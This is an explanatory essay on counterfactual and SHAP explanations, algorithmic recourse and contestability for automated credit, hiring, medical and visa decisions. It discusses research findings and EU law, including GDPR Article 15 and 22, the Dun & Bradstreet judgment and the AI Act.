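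| Similar people get similar advice (stability around the input) | Others of about her age, income and savings should also save some $10,000 more | A friend who has only a card copies her, cancels it, and drops from 0.7 to 0.1 |

Anyone who sees the whole four-row table can spot these traps, but they are harder to find in a complex model. Günther and colleagues trained a single decision tree and a random forest of 20 trees on the same Californian census data to predict whether a person has a high income. In the example they show, the tree met all three assumptions and the forest met none. The forest's counterfactual involved longer working hours, but working even longer than it required brought back the unfavorable prediction. A person could get similar advice from either model and be unable to tell which one produced it.

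The mathematics supports this worry. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases. They prove that a counterfactual is uninformative if all one knows is that the model is a differentiable function. It reveals the decision for only one more case. Counterfactuals become informative if one also knows a limit on how quickly the score can change. Suppose that the saver's score at $14,000 would be 0.70, that the threshold is 0.65, and that the bank guarantees that a $1,000 change in savings never changes the score by more than 0.01. She then knows that, with everything else unchanged, any balance from $9,000 to $19,000 keeps her score at or above the threshold.

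A promise that more savings never hurt, known as monotonicity, would not be enough. Günther and colleagues prove in their paper on explanation cards that monotonicity alone leaves a counterfactual uninformative. The promise applies only to people who match the counterfactual exactly in every other respect. A person drawn at random almost surely doesn't match it, and the saver won't either in two years' time.

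### One change brings others with it

The second assumption is especially likely to fail because following the advice may change other features. Wachter and colleagues' definition holds all other features constant, which people can't always do. For example, someone who changes jobs to earn more also goes back to zero years with her employer.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that ignoring how a change in one feature affects another can make the advice too demanding. In their example, a bank lends if an applicant's salary plus five times her savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people like her save 30% of what they earn, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to her savings, which brings her to exactly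 $225,000 (85,000 + 5 × 28,000). If she followed the bank's advice on salary, she would seek a raise of $25,000 when $10,000 is enough.

In other cases the advice fails altogether. A farming team might learn that the predicted yield would be better for a rice paddy at a higher altitude. But if they move uphill, the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 meters, and the prediction may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that following a counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to work only if the features a person changes don't affect any others.

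They propose searching for the easiest action instead of the nearest case, and taking all of the action's effects into account. This requires a causal model of how features such as salary, savings and employment affect one another. Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoided one because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to lay people. That is a fair reason to leave causes out of an explanation of a past decision, but a weaker one when the recipient will act on the explanation, since she will have to live with the effects it ignored.

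### By the time she reapplies

Ustun and colleagues define recourse relative to a fixed model, but lenders change their models and can also change the approval threshold. If the refused applicant's lender raises the threshold from 0.65 to 0.75, repaying the loan will no longer get her approved, although canceling the card still will.

Several groups have measured how often advice still works after such changes. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compares methods that build in a safety margin. The counterfactuals from one method still worked with 97.9% to 99.2% of the models that the researchers retrained or rebuilt with a different architecture. Another method did well on small random changes to the model's parameters, but its success rate across all the kinds of change tested ranged from 58.5% on breast cancer data to 95.7% on wine data. Some of these methods come with a mathematical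 certificate, but it covers only limited parameter changes, not retraining. The high success rates therefore depend on how the researchers retrained their models, and a lender that retrained differently could invalidate much of the advice.

The results are worse when the world itself changes. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, added artificial trends, such as fluctuating incomes, to three datasets. They compared standard methods with a new one that forecasts how a person's features will change and bases its advice on that forecast. The standard advice in the table ignores causal effects but includes a small safety margin.

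| Dataset | Standard advice that works at first | Standard advice that works 50 time steps later | Forecast-based advice that works 50 time steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 99% | 88% | 96% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 43% | 78% |
| Loan | 92% | 13% | 72% |

In the Loan data, people could change their income and their savings, and income followed a trend. The standard methods left income out of their recommendations, so a person could do everything they recommended and still fall short because her income had dropped in the meantime. De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed safety margin, however large, some trend will eventually make it too small. The forecasts aren't reliable either, since the 72% is an average over ten runs with very different results.

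All these trends are simulated. De Toni and colleagues could not test their method on people who had reapplied for loans, because banks rarely publish such records. The experiments show that advice can quickly become outdated, but not how often this happens in practice.

*Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) also finds that standard and robust counterfactuals systematically lose validity when the data keep changing, and proposes repairing them each time the model is updated. A repair would help someone who hasn't yet acted on the original advice, but it does little for an applicant who has already canceled her card and is now told to repay the loan instead.

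Advice can also stop working because people follow it. A company might tell rejected software engineers to get a master's degree or to post more code on GitHub, because past successful applicants had one or the other. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, point out that anyone can inflate GitHub activity with an automatic tool. If many people do so, it stops being a sign of skill, and the company's next model will give it no weight. In a simulation based on college admissions data, the acceptance rate among people who had followed standard counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80% after the college refitted its model on data that included them. König and colleagues set up the simulation so that the superficial change was easier to make, so this result is closer to a bad case than a typical one. In the same simulation, the acceptance rate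 did not fall for people who followed advice that aimed to make them better qualified. But König and colleagues also construct an example in which such advice fails, because weaker candidates all get the recommended degree and it becomes less predictive.

When places are limited, an applicant can meet the target they were given and still be rejected. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) describes a case in which people all follow their advice, but one of them loses a place to a newcomer with a higher score. It proposes advice that accounts for this competition and is valid for a set period.

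Wachter and colleagues describe a simpler remedy in their original paper. The provider could keep the old model for people who have received advice based on it, or promise in a contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a certain time. This would shift the risk of a new model or a higher threshold from the applicant to the lender. A lender would hesitate to make such a promise about a change that doesn't make the applicant a better borrower. That seems an advantage, because it would give providers a reason to recommend only changes that improve a person's qualifications, as König and colleagues want.

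### The lender picks the advice

One refusal usually has many correct counterfactuals. The refused applicant has two that are equally near, since each changes one commitment. Günther and colleagues note that even the strict definition of a counterfactual, as the nearest case with a different outcome, doesn't always single one out. In practice, the software often uses a rough search that may not find the nearest case.

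The lender can therefore choose which true explanation to give, as it can with SHAP values. If it issued her credit card and a competitor made the loan, it may prefer to tell her to repay the loan. Repaying the loan would give her a score of 0.7, just above the threshold, while canceling the card would give her 0.8. König and colleagues warn that providers could use recommendations to steer applicants toward the institution's goals, which may conflict with the applicants' own.

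Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people a varied set of counterfactuals, but expect reasonable limits on the number, partly to protect trade secrets. For this applicant, two would be enough if the lender included the scores and told her she should choose only one.

### Explanation cards

The most direct way to address these problems is to tell recipients which conclusions they may draw. Günther and colleagues call such a statement an explanation card. The provider, who can query the model, works out which natural interpretations of the explanation are correct in this case and states the result plainly. Recipients no longer have to guess, and the provider becomes responsible for the interpretation as well as the numbers.

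Their loan card is for an applicant to a model trained on German credit data. It advises her to open a savings account and put at least 100 German marks in it. The advice holds as long as her savings stay above 100 marks and she does not open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, but a new job or a change in the number of her dependents might. Similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings, get the same refusal and the same advice. No applicant would guess the condition about the checking account, and this one could easily break it on the day she opened her savings account.

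The conditions are easy to find because the model behind this card is a decision tree. The tree's questions divide people into boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same decision. The advice is safe throughout the box that contains the counterfactual. Günther and colleagues find the similar applicants by shifting this box back by the recommended change and keeping the part that overlaps with the applicant's own box. They prove that a counterfactual surrounded by such a region is informative even if the model could be any continuous function. The region might still be tiny, but the card shows its size. The provider would need another way to establish the region for a forest or a neural network.

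A very short card could advise the refused applicant to cancel her credit card or repay her loan, but not both, because the lender refuses people who have neither. She would also need a date until which the lender will honor the advice. The German card gives no such date, and its conditions cover changes in the applicant's life but not changes in the model.

The second example concerns a doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction of heart disease. She might see a SHAP value of −0.22 for the age of a 43-year-old patient, and a plot in which older patients have higher values. She would naturally conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk if he were older. In one of Günther and colleagues' examples, the SHAP values of similar patients rise with age in this way, but the model's score for the patient in question falls when the researchers increase only his age.

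The SHAP card is designed to expose such cases. It gives the patient's score and describes a group of similar patients, for example men aged 29 to 62 with resting blood pressure between 112 and 160. For each feature, it plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients with a trend line through them. Two dotted lines show the largest and smallest changes in the score when the provider varies that feature for each of these patients. If the dotted lines for age are close to the trend line, the doctor can read the trend line as roughly the effect of age on the score.

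This works when each SHAP value in the group depends almost entirely on its own feature, because the model is then close to a sum of separate effects there. A theorem shows that if each of d SHAP values has a variance of at most ε once its own feature is fixed, a sum of separate effects matches the model with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. This bound can be loose. With ten features and ε = 0.001, it allows a typical error of about 0.3, and the patient on the sample card has a score of only 0.565. The dotted lines are more useful because they come from running the model, although they cover only the patients in the sample.

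Sometimes the dotted lines are so far apart that a doctor can't tell from the plot how age affects the score. The same model produced a usable card for one patient and a card like this for another. The doctor then learns that she can't safely interpret the plot, which doesn't help her assess the prediction but may stop her from trusting the prediction for a bad reason.

Günther and colleagues have not tested the cards on applicants or doctors and leave user studies to future work. The nearest evidence they cite is a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues, in which lay people found counterfactuals that covered a region of cases easier to understand than those that covered a single case. This is encouraging for the loan card, but the SHAP card takes much more effort to read, and Günther and colleagues hope that somebody will develop a simpler one.

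## What does a person need in order to contest a decision?

A person who contests a refusal claims that it was wrong when the lender made it, and she wants the lender to reverse it even though nothing about her has changed. This differs from recourse, which is for people who accept a refusal and want a different answer next time. To contest the refusal, she needs evidence of a mistake, and she might allege several kinds.

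| Ground | Example | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| A false input | The lender's record lists a loan she doesn't have | The record, and proof of the truth |
| A missing fact | She has paid her rent on time for ten years, which the model ignores | The fact, and a reason to think it bears on repayment |
| An unlawful or irrelevant factor | The lender would have approved a man with the same record | The model's score for that man |
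| A faulty rule | People with both a card and a loan repay as often as people with one | Repayment figures for past borrowers |
| A broken procedure | The lender promised that a loan officer would review her file, and nobody did | A log of who handled the case |

She can supply a missing fact herself. For the other grounds, most of the evidence is in the lender's hands.

### A loan that belongs to someone else

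Suppose the refused applicant has a credit card but no other loan, and the loan on her record belongs to another woman with the same name. With correct data she would score 0.7 instead of 0.6, and the lender would approve her. Mistakes like this happen, and in 2021 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned companies that screen tenants and job applicants not to match records by name alone, because people can lose a home or a job over a namesake's bad credit history.

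Each of the following statements is true of the lender's model or its record, but they would lead her to very different conclusions.

| What the lender tells her | What she would probably conclude |
|---|---|
| It refused her because of her existing credit commitments | It must mean her card |
| SHAP values: card 0, other loan +0.05 | The record is wrong, but the mistake helped her |
| It would have approved her without the card | She should cancel the card |
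| It would have approved her without the other loan | The lender has made a mistake |
| Its record shows one card and one other loan | The lender has made a mistake |

The SHAP values at least include the loan, but they also give her a reason not to report the error. She would expect a correction to lower her score by 0.05, when it would actually raise her score by 0.1.

The advice to cancel the card is worse, because it works only while the record stays wrong. Once she cancels the card, the lender sees an applicant with just a loan, who scores 0.8. If somebody then corrects the record, she has neither a loan nor a card and scores 0.1.

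The counterfactual about the loan exposes the error, but the lender could instead have given her the equally correct one about the card. Only the last statement is sure to reveal the false record, and the lender can produce it without an explanation method.

### Why an oddity in the model is weak evidence

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what would oblige a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards. They define three decisions about the same person:

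- The *normatively correct* decision depends on what the lender really wants to know. It is approval if she would in fact repay.
- The *epistemically correct* decision depends on the true probability p(x) that a person with her real features x would repay. It is approval if p(x) is above the lender's threshold τ.
- The *actual* decision depends on the model's estimate p̂ and on the features in the record, x̃. It is approval if p̂(x̃) is above τ.

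A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. If the lender's four scores are the true probabilities, its refusal of the applicant is epistemically contestable, because p(x) is 0.7 and p̂(x̃) is 0.6. We don't yet know whether it is normatively contestable, because that depends on whether she would have repaid.

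Behavior that conflicts with common sense does not always show that a decision was wrong, although many researchers have hoped that explanations revealing such behavior would help people contest decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a model trained on German credit data that refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. If requests this similar should get the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake could be the hypothetical approval, in which case the refusal was right.

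In one constructed example, each loan applicant has a single feature x between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repaying, and the threshold for a loan is 0.5. The model's score is 2x until x reaches 0.5, then falls at the same rate, so the model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. Someone at 0.2 can truthfully complain that the model would have approved a person at 0.26. But neither of them should get a loan, so the model's mistake is approving the person at 0.26, not rejecting the person at 0.2.

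Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision like this *somewhere contestable*, meaning that the model decides wrongly about some case near the person's own. They prove that counterfactuals and anchors can show this when they conflict with a correct intuition. LIME can show only that some nearby probability estimate is off, which may not affect any decision. Most models make errors somewhere, so a lender could admit to one and still stand by its refusal. The intuitions can also be wrong. For example, a lender has a good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, however similar they are otherwise.

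The German example comes from a decision tree that its designers allowed to grow without limit. The tree was correct in about 68% of test cases, while approving everybody would have been correct in about 70%. The example illustrates a logical point but gives little evidence of how often good models behave so oddly.

The false loan is an even harder case for explanation methods. Freiesleben and colleagues say that a decision can be wrong only if there is an error somewhere nearby, but their proof assumes that the record is correct. The lender's model may be right about every possible applicant, including those who really have both a card and a loan. An expert could then study the model without ever finding the mistake, which is in the data.

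### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they consider strong enough to reverse a decision. One is disagreement among equally good models, known as predictive multiplicity. Developers could usually have trained many other models with about the same accuracy, for instance by starting from a different random number. The lender would train a sample of these and report the decision each would have produced.

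Suppose 70 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 approve her. If she should get the loan, 70 models are wrong about her, and if she shouldn't, 30 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. That is a good reason to look at her case again, but less clearly a reason to reverse the decision. This minimum is the smaller of the two shares, which can never exceed half, so it can't by itself show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. The calculation also assumes correct data. If her record lists a false loan, all 100 models would use it and might all refuse her.

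To contest a decision based on a false input, an applicant has to prove the true value and show that using it changes the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues propose *what-if access*, which would let her run the model on a limited number of inputs of her choice. Even if the lender kept its record from her, she would need only one query. She could enter her true details, get a score of 0.7, and ask why the lender had refused someone above its threshold. If the lender replied that the score was unreliable, it would cast doubt on the model it uses for everyone.

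The third kind, *overruling evidence*, consists of facts that the model did not use. If a detection system flags a student's essay as cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and the essay's version history. The system's result may have been correct given the text alone, but the notes and version history are now evidence too.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that decisions based on more facts are wrong no more often, provided the predictions make the best possible use of the facts. This is true for a threshold of one half but not for every threshold. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose probability of repaying is at least 0.65, and 100 applicants look alike to it. Seventy of them would repay, so it approves them all and makes 30 mistakes. A new fact then splits them into 50 people of whom 40 would repay and 50 of whom 30 would. The lender approves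 only the first group. Ten of them default, and it has turned away 30 good borrowers in the second group, which makes 40 mistakes. The lender is still better off, because its threshold implies that a default costs it almost twice as much as a lost customer, but the applicants as a group are not. A right to submit new facts therefore needs a different defense. A simple one is that a lender that says it refuses people because they are unlikely to repay should listen to evidence that a particular applicant is likely to.

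When an applicant presents a new fact that none of the lender's models includes, she has to argue how much it should count, and the two sides will probably end up negotiating.

### When a counterfactual is enough

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving the person affected by a decision information she can use as a basis for demanding that it be revoked. The information needs to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review but not necessarily enough to overturn the decision.

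By this standard, a counterfactual can be very good evidence of discrimination. If a company would have interviewed a rejected candidate had he been white, with everything else the same, he can demand a review on that basis alone, even if an extra year of experience would also have got him the interview and was a smaller change. Contesting a decision therefore often requires different counterfactuals from seeking recourse.

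Other cases of discrimination require more than a counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who applied for low-skill service jobs and did badly on the employers' personality tests. He needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also needed to show that his illness had lowered the result but did not affect his work. An employer's software could supply only the counterfactual about the interview.

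The right counterfactual may also be hard to find. A model that favors white men might treat a nonwhite woman no better if only her race or only her gender were different, but better if both were. The number of combinations of changes to test rises from three with two attributes to 31 with five.

Counterfactuals are less useful when a generally accurate model is wrong about one person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that it would predict low risk if he ate meat. The model has presumably learned that vegans often get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which pattern to challenge, but he needs medical knowledge to see why it doesn't apply to him.

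Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in the data. Aisha, who applies for a mortgage, could discover that the bank has her debts wrong if it happened to tell her the debt-to-income ratio it required, but it would be much simpler for the bank to ask her to check its record. This agrees with Freiesleben and colleagues' advice and with the case of the false loan.

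Both papers conclude that a single explanation chosen by the provider is not enough and that people should be able to query the model themselves. They differ most visibly over Yaojun's case. Huang and Grote think that a faulty local pattern is evidence that the model is wrong about him, while Freiesleben and colleagues would call it very weak evidence. Much of this difference comes from the standards they apply, since evidence too weak to reverse a decision can still justify reviewing it. The strongest part of Yaojun's case is his diagnosis, which Freiesleben and colleagues would count as overruling evidence.

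The two papers treat discrimination differently. Freiesleben and colleagues leave it aside because they hold the lender only to its own standards. A model that used race might estimate repayment accurately, so its decisions could be epistemically correct and still be illegal. They also assume that the lender wants to correct its mistakes, and leave conflicts of interest to future work. Huang and Grote assume from the start that the decision-maker and the person contesting the decision are adversaries. Bordt and colleagues' argument suggests that this is the safer assumption.

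### What happened in 168 disputes

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) tries to test whether explanations or evidence matter more when people challenge algorithmic decisions. Stewart used legal databases, enforcement records, journalism and academic surveys to find 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025, in areas such as hiring, housing, credit, policing and public benefits.

Stewart coded each case for access to evidence, quality of explanation and outcome. Full access meant the challengers obtained the inputs, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant they had outputs or could infer patterns from aggregate data. A high-quality explanation disclosed specific factors with weights, thresholds or amounts. Success meant a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment or injunction, or a formal finding by a regulator.

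Of the 120 cases that had ended, 109 involved challengers with some access to evidence, who succeeded in 101. Challengers without access succeeded in 1 of the other 11. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference to their success.

| Explanation given | Successes with access to evidence | Successes without access |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
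| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

Evidence doesn't help a person contest a decision if the law doesn't recognize their complaint. Six of the claims that failed despite access were against online platforms, and Stewart attributes those failures to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability.

The contrast doesn't show what would happen if more people had access. Stewart calls the finding diagnostic and says it almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people with strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win.

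Stewart's coding of the cases adds to this problem. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, so challengers could be counted as having access because their complaint was well founded. Some cases without access also failed for unrelated reasons. Three of them, brought by Uber and Lyft drivers, ended because the drivers were bound to arbitration, so losing early may be why they lacked evidence.

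The figures are also less precise than they look. Stewart coded everything alone and, when recoding 50 cases two weeks later, changed the rating of explanation quality in six. The two counts of cases without access, 11 and 13, don't match. The text also describes three failures as cases with access, but the appendix lists them as cases without it. The large gap remains despite these problems, but the finding about explanations depends on four losing cases in which people had a detailed explanation and no evidence. Those cases show only that such an explanation doesn't guarantee success, which few people would dispute.

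### Refused a visa

Canada's system for processing visitor visas is easier to explain to reviewers than to applicants. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the department responsible, uses software to sort applications from abroad by complexity. In routine cases, the software also approves the applicant's eligibility, which is one part of the decision. *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, a 2022 IRCC briefing, gives some people Canada has approved in the past ten years as an example of routine cases. IRCC (2022) says that the system never refuses an application or recommends refusing one, and that officers make every final decision.

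*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official documents about this system with what applicants wrote online. The department had completed an impact assessment with 65 questions about risk, only nine of which asked for a long answer. It rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as little or none. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model, a decision tree, and praised its transparency. When the reviewers suggested trying more complex models, the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

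The researchers also collected about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. They used software to group the posts by topic, then read and coded the three groups that dealt specifically with visitor visas, about 5% of the total. One person wrote about a friend who was refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend had reported having C$1,500 for the stay, and the person asked, "Is this not enough?" The refusal letter said that the friend's finances were insufficient for the purpose of his travel and that the officer was not satisfied he would leave Canada.

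The applicant could not tell from the letter which mistake to allege, if there was one. The officer might have thought C$1,500 too little for four hours, or might have compared it with the cost of the whole journey. In the second case, the applicant could have explained that he had more money for the journey. Other users typically advised refused applicants to use their next application to show that they owned property, include an employer's letter granting leave, and avoid any hint that they wanted to immigrate. Das and colleagues observe that people mostly tried to work out what the refusal meant rather than dispute it outright.

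Examining the decision tree could not have answered his question either, because an officer had refused him. The tree may still have affected him by sending his application to an officer for a full assessment instead of approving his eligibility automatically. But the letter as quoted gives only the officer's reasons, and the public assessment reveals little about which features the tree uses. Applicants guessed that their nationality or a US visa might matter. They also compared waiting times, which one user said had risen from around 210 days to over 390. Even a successful challenge might have come too late for one pregnant woman, whose parents had already been refused once and who wondered whether to apply again before the birth or wait until the next year.

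Das and colleagues describe three gaps between the official account and the applicants' experience: applicants lack access to the logic of the decision, their position depends on where they come from, and delays disrupt their families and work. The Reddit posts support the claim about origin less well than the other two, because speculation about nationality is not evidence that it affected anyone's result. Reddit users are also not a representative sample, and the researchers could not check how the system had sorted any of the users' applications.

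According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals*, the department has sent the officer's own notes with most refusals of temporary visas since July 2025 and with most refusals of permanent residence since May 2026. The posts that Das and colleagues collected in September 2025 go back to 2021, so many of them probably concern refusals without notes. The man with the layover might have learned from a note what the officer had compared his C$1,500 with. But the department may remove sensitive parts of the notes. It tells people who go to court to state that they have not received the reasons, even if they have a note, so that the court can request the full version.

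### What access to evidence would cost

Stewart proposes a right for people to test the system that decided their case. They would have 30 days to request access, and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their case to the same version of the model. In Stewart's example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a threshold of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and scores 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, though it doesn't prove unlawful discrimination.

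Providers will object that outsiders could reconstruct the model or learn to game it. Stewart replies that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possibilities in a model with 10 to 50 features. But 50 queries would be more than enough to reveal the refused applicant's entire four-row table, and people could pool their queries. Huang and Grote also want a limit on queries, partly because queries can leak private information about others. A provider might also cheat by running a cleaner model for tests than for real decisions, so Stewart wants regulators to make unannounced checks.

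The query limit that protects the provider also makes the test less conclusive. Bilodeau and colleagues' method for checking ten suspect features needed about 20,000 queries to be reliable. With 50, Maria can find a problem if she looks in the right place, but she can't rule one out, so an employer could not fairly treat a clean result as proof that its system was sound.

Knowing where to look for evidence takes expertise. Huang and Grote suggest case workers who know the law, the field and previous disputes, and who might have told Behm to ask about the personality test. Stewart suggests standard sets of automated tests, plain-language reports and publicly funded help, but accepts that most people may still need a professional. Trained testers have long done this kind of work for housing applicants in the US. Without such help, people who already have lawyers would be best able to use a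 right to evidence.

These burdens vary a great deal between kinds of evidence, and the least burdensome kind would have been enough for the woman with the false loan. Showing her the two facts on her record reveals no scores, and she needs no training to spot the one that is wrong. A Nubank customer would find it harder, because the bank's model condenses her transaction history into numbers that nobody could check, though she could still check the transactions. It seems reasonable to require the record and a rerun with corrected data in every case, and to reserve paid experts and samples of alternative models for decisions with more at stake.

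Explanations would still be useful as hints about what to test, as they already are for developers. If the applicant's SHAP values suggested that the false loan had helped her, a single query without the loan would show her that she would have been approved without it.

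## What does the law require an explanation to make possible?

The woman with someone else's loan on her record needs to see that record. Which law applies determines whether the lender must show it to her and what else it must explain. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act both contain duties to explain. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. These laws differ in who the explanation is for and what that person should be able to do with it.

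### A phone contract for €10 a month

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorizes, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organization that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the regulation doesn't define "meaningful".

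The most detailed answer so far is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrets entitled it to say no more than it already had. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her counted equally toward it. In 2019 a federal court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. When she tried to have the ruling enforced, Vienna's city council decided that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing new.

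There were also clear signs that the company's information was wrong. The score it sent CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. Even a good explanation of that score would not have helped her challenge a refusal based on a different assessment.

The Vienna court that heard her next case appointed an expert to say what information the company had to give her. The expert said it should disclose the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires so much.

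### What "meaningful" means

The Court of Justice held that the main purpose of the right to information in Article 15(1)(h) is to let people effectively express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do unless they understand the reasons for it. The regulation's wording gives some support to this practical reading. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words that mean "useful" where the English has "meaningful", and the Court treated the various versions as complementary.

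The Court concluded that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it had used them. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful, and the Court held that the company would have to explain any difference between the score it sent her and the one that led to the refusal.

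A bare formula is not enough because it is neither concise nor intelligible to the person who receives it, and a detailed description of every step fails for the same reason. This objection concerns the form of the explanation, so an organization may still disclose a model that people can read. The refused applicant's lender, for example, could send her its four-row table. A European bank with a model like Nubank's could not comply by publishing the model's parameters. It also could not use complexity as an excuse, because the Court held that complicated processing doesn't relieve an organization of its duty to explain.

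The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and has the same weaknesses. A lender could follow the suggestion and still leave the woman with the false loan unaware of the error. The phrase "the extent to which" could also be read more generously, to cover several changes and their combinations, which for this applicant would amount to the whole table. The Court left the choice to the national court.

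Another part of Article 15 helps her more, because it gives her access to the personal data themselves. The Court distinguished this right from the right to an explanation and said it exists so that people can make sure their data are correct. She can therefore ask for her record, find the loan and have it removed. She can also ask for her score, because the Court counted a credit profile that a company generates about someone as that person's data.

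She may not be able to check the explanation against the model. The list of other people's scores, which the expert wanted for that purpose, contains their personal data, and the company may regard its formula as a trade secret. The Court held that a company that raises such an objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. It rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever access would compromise a trade secret. The person may therefore have to rely on an official to examine the evidence for her. That official will need the time and expertise to examine a scoring model, and the Vienna court had already needed to appoint an expert for a formula that was probably much simpler than a neural network.

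### When a human signs the refusal

These requirements apply only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. A bank might try to avoid them by having an employee approve each refusal, or a credit agency might argue that it only calculates scores and leaves decisions to its customers. The Court of Justice addressed the second argument in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. CK could therefore demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, even though it was the phone operator that had refused her.

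Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, points out that people who act on a computer's recommendation may follow it blindly, because they lack time or skill or want to avoid responsibility. When they do, the risks of discrimination are similar to those of a fully automated decision. But an applicant refused by a bank usually can't tell from the letter whether the employee who signed it considered her file or just clicked a button, so she may not know whether she has the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h).

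### The AI Act: the bank as reader

The AI Act has a separate provision for deployers, the organizations or people that use an AI system under their own authority, such as a bank that buys a credit-scoring model. Article 13(1) requires the provider that develops a high-risk system to make it transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions for use, which cover matters such as the system's accuracy and its known risks.

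Under this requirement, the organization using a system must be able to interpret and use its output. A provider could publish a great deal of correct information and still fall short if that information did not enable the bank's staff to use the scores properly. It might comply without a feature attribution for every case, for instance by showing clearly for which kinds of applicant the scores are unreliable. But a bank may have staff who can interpret a score even if the loan officer at the counter cannot. Article 14, on human oversight, addresses the individual operator more directly. The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware that they may trust it too much, and disregard or reverse it in a particular case.

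Neither article defines "appropriately". It could mean only that the bank follows the instructions. It could also mean appropriate reliance, which is following the output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The second reading is far more demanding, and under it only tests with real operators could establish compliance.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, 2026, gave providers more time by postponing most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the systems affected include those for employment, education and credit assessment. For these, Article 13 will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

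### The AI Act: the person affected

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including those for credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits and visas. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's preamble adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

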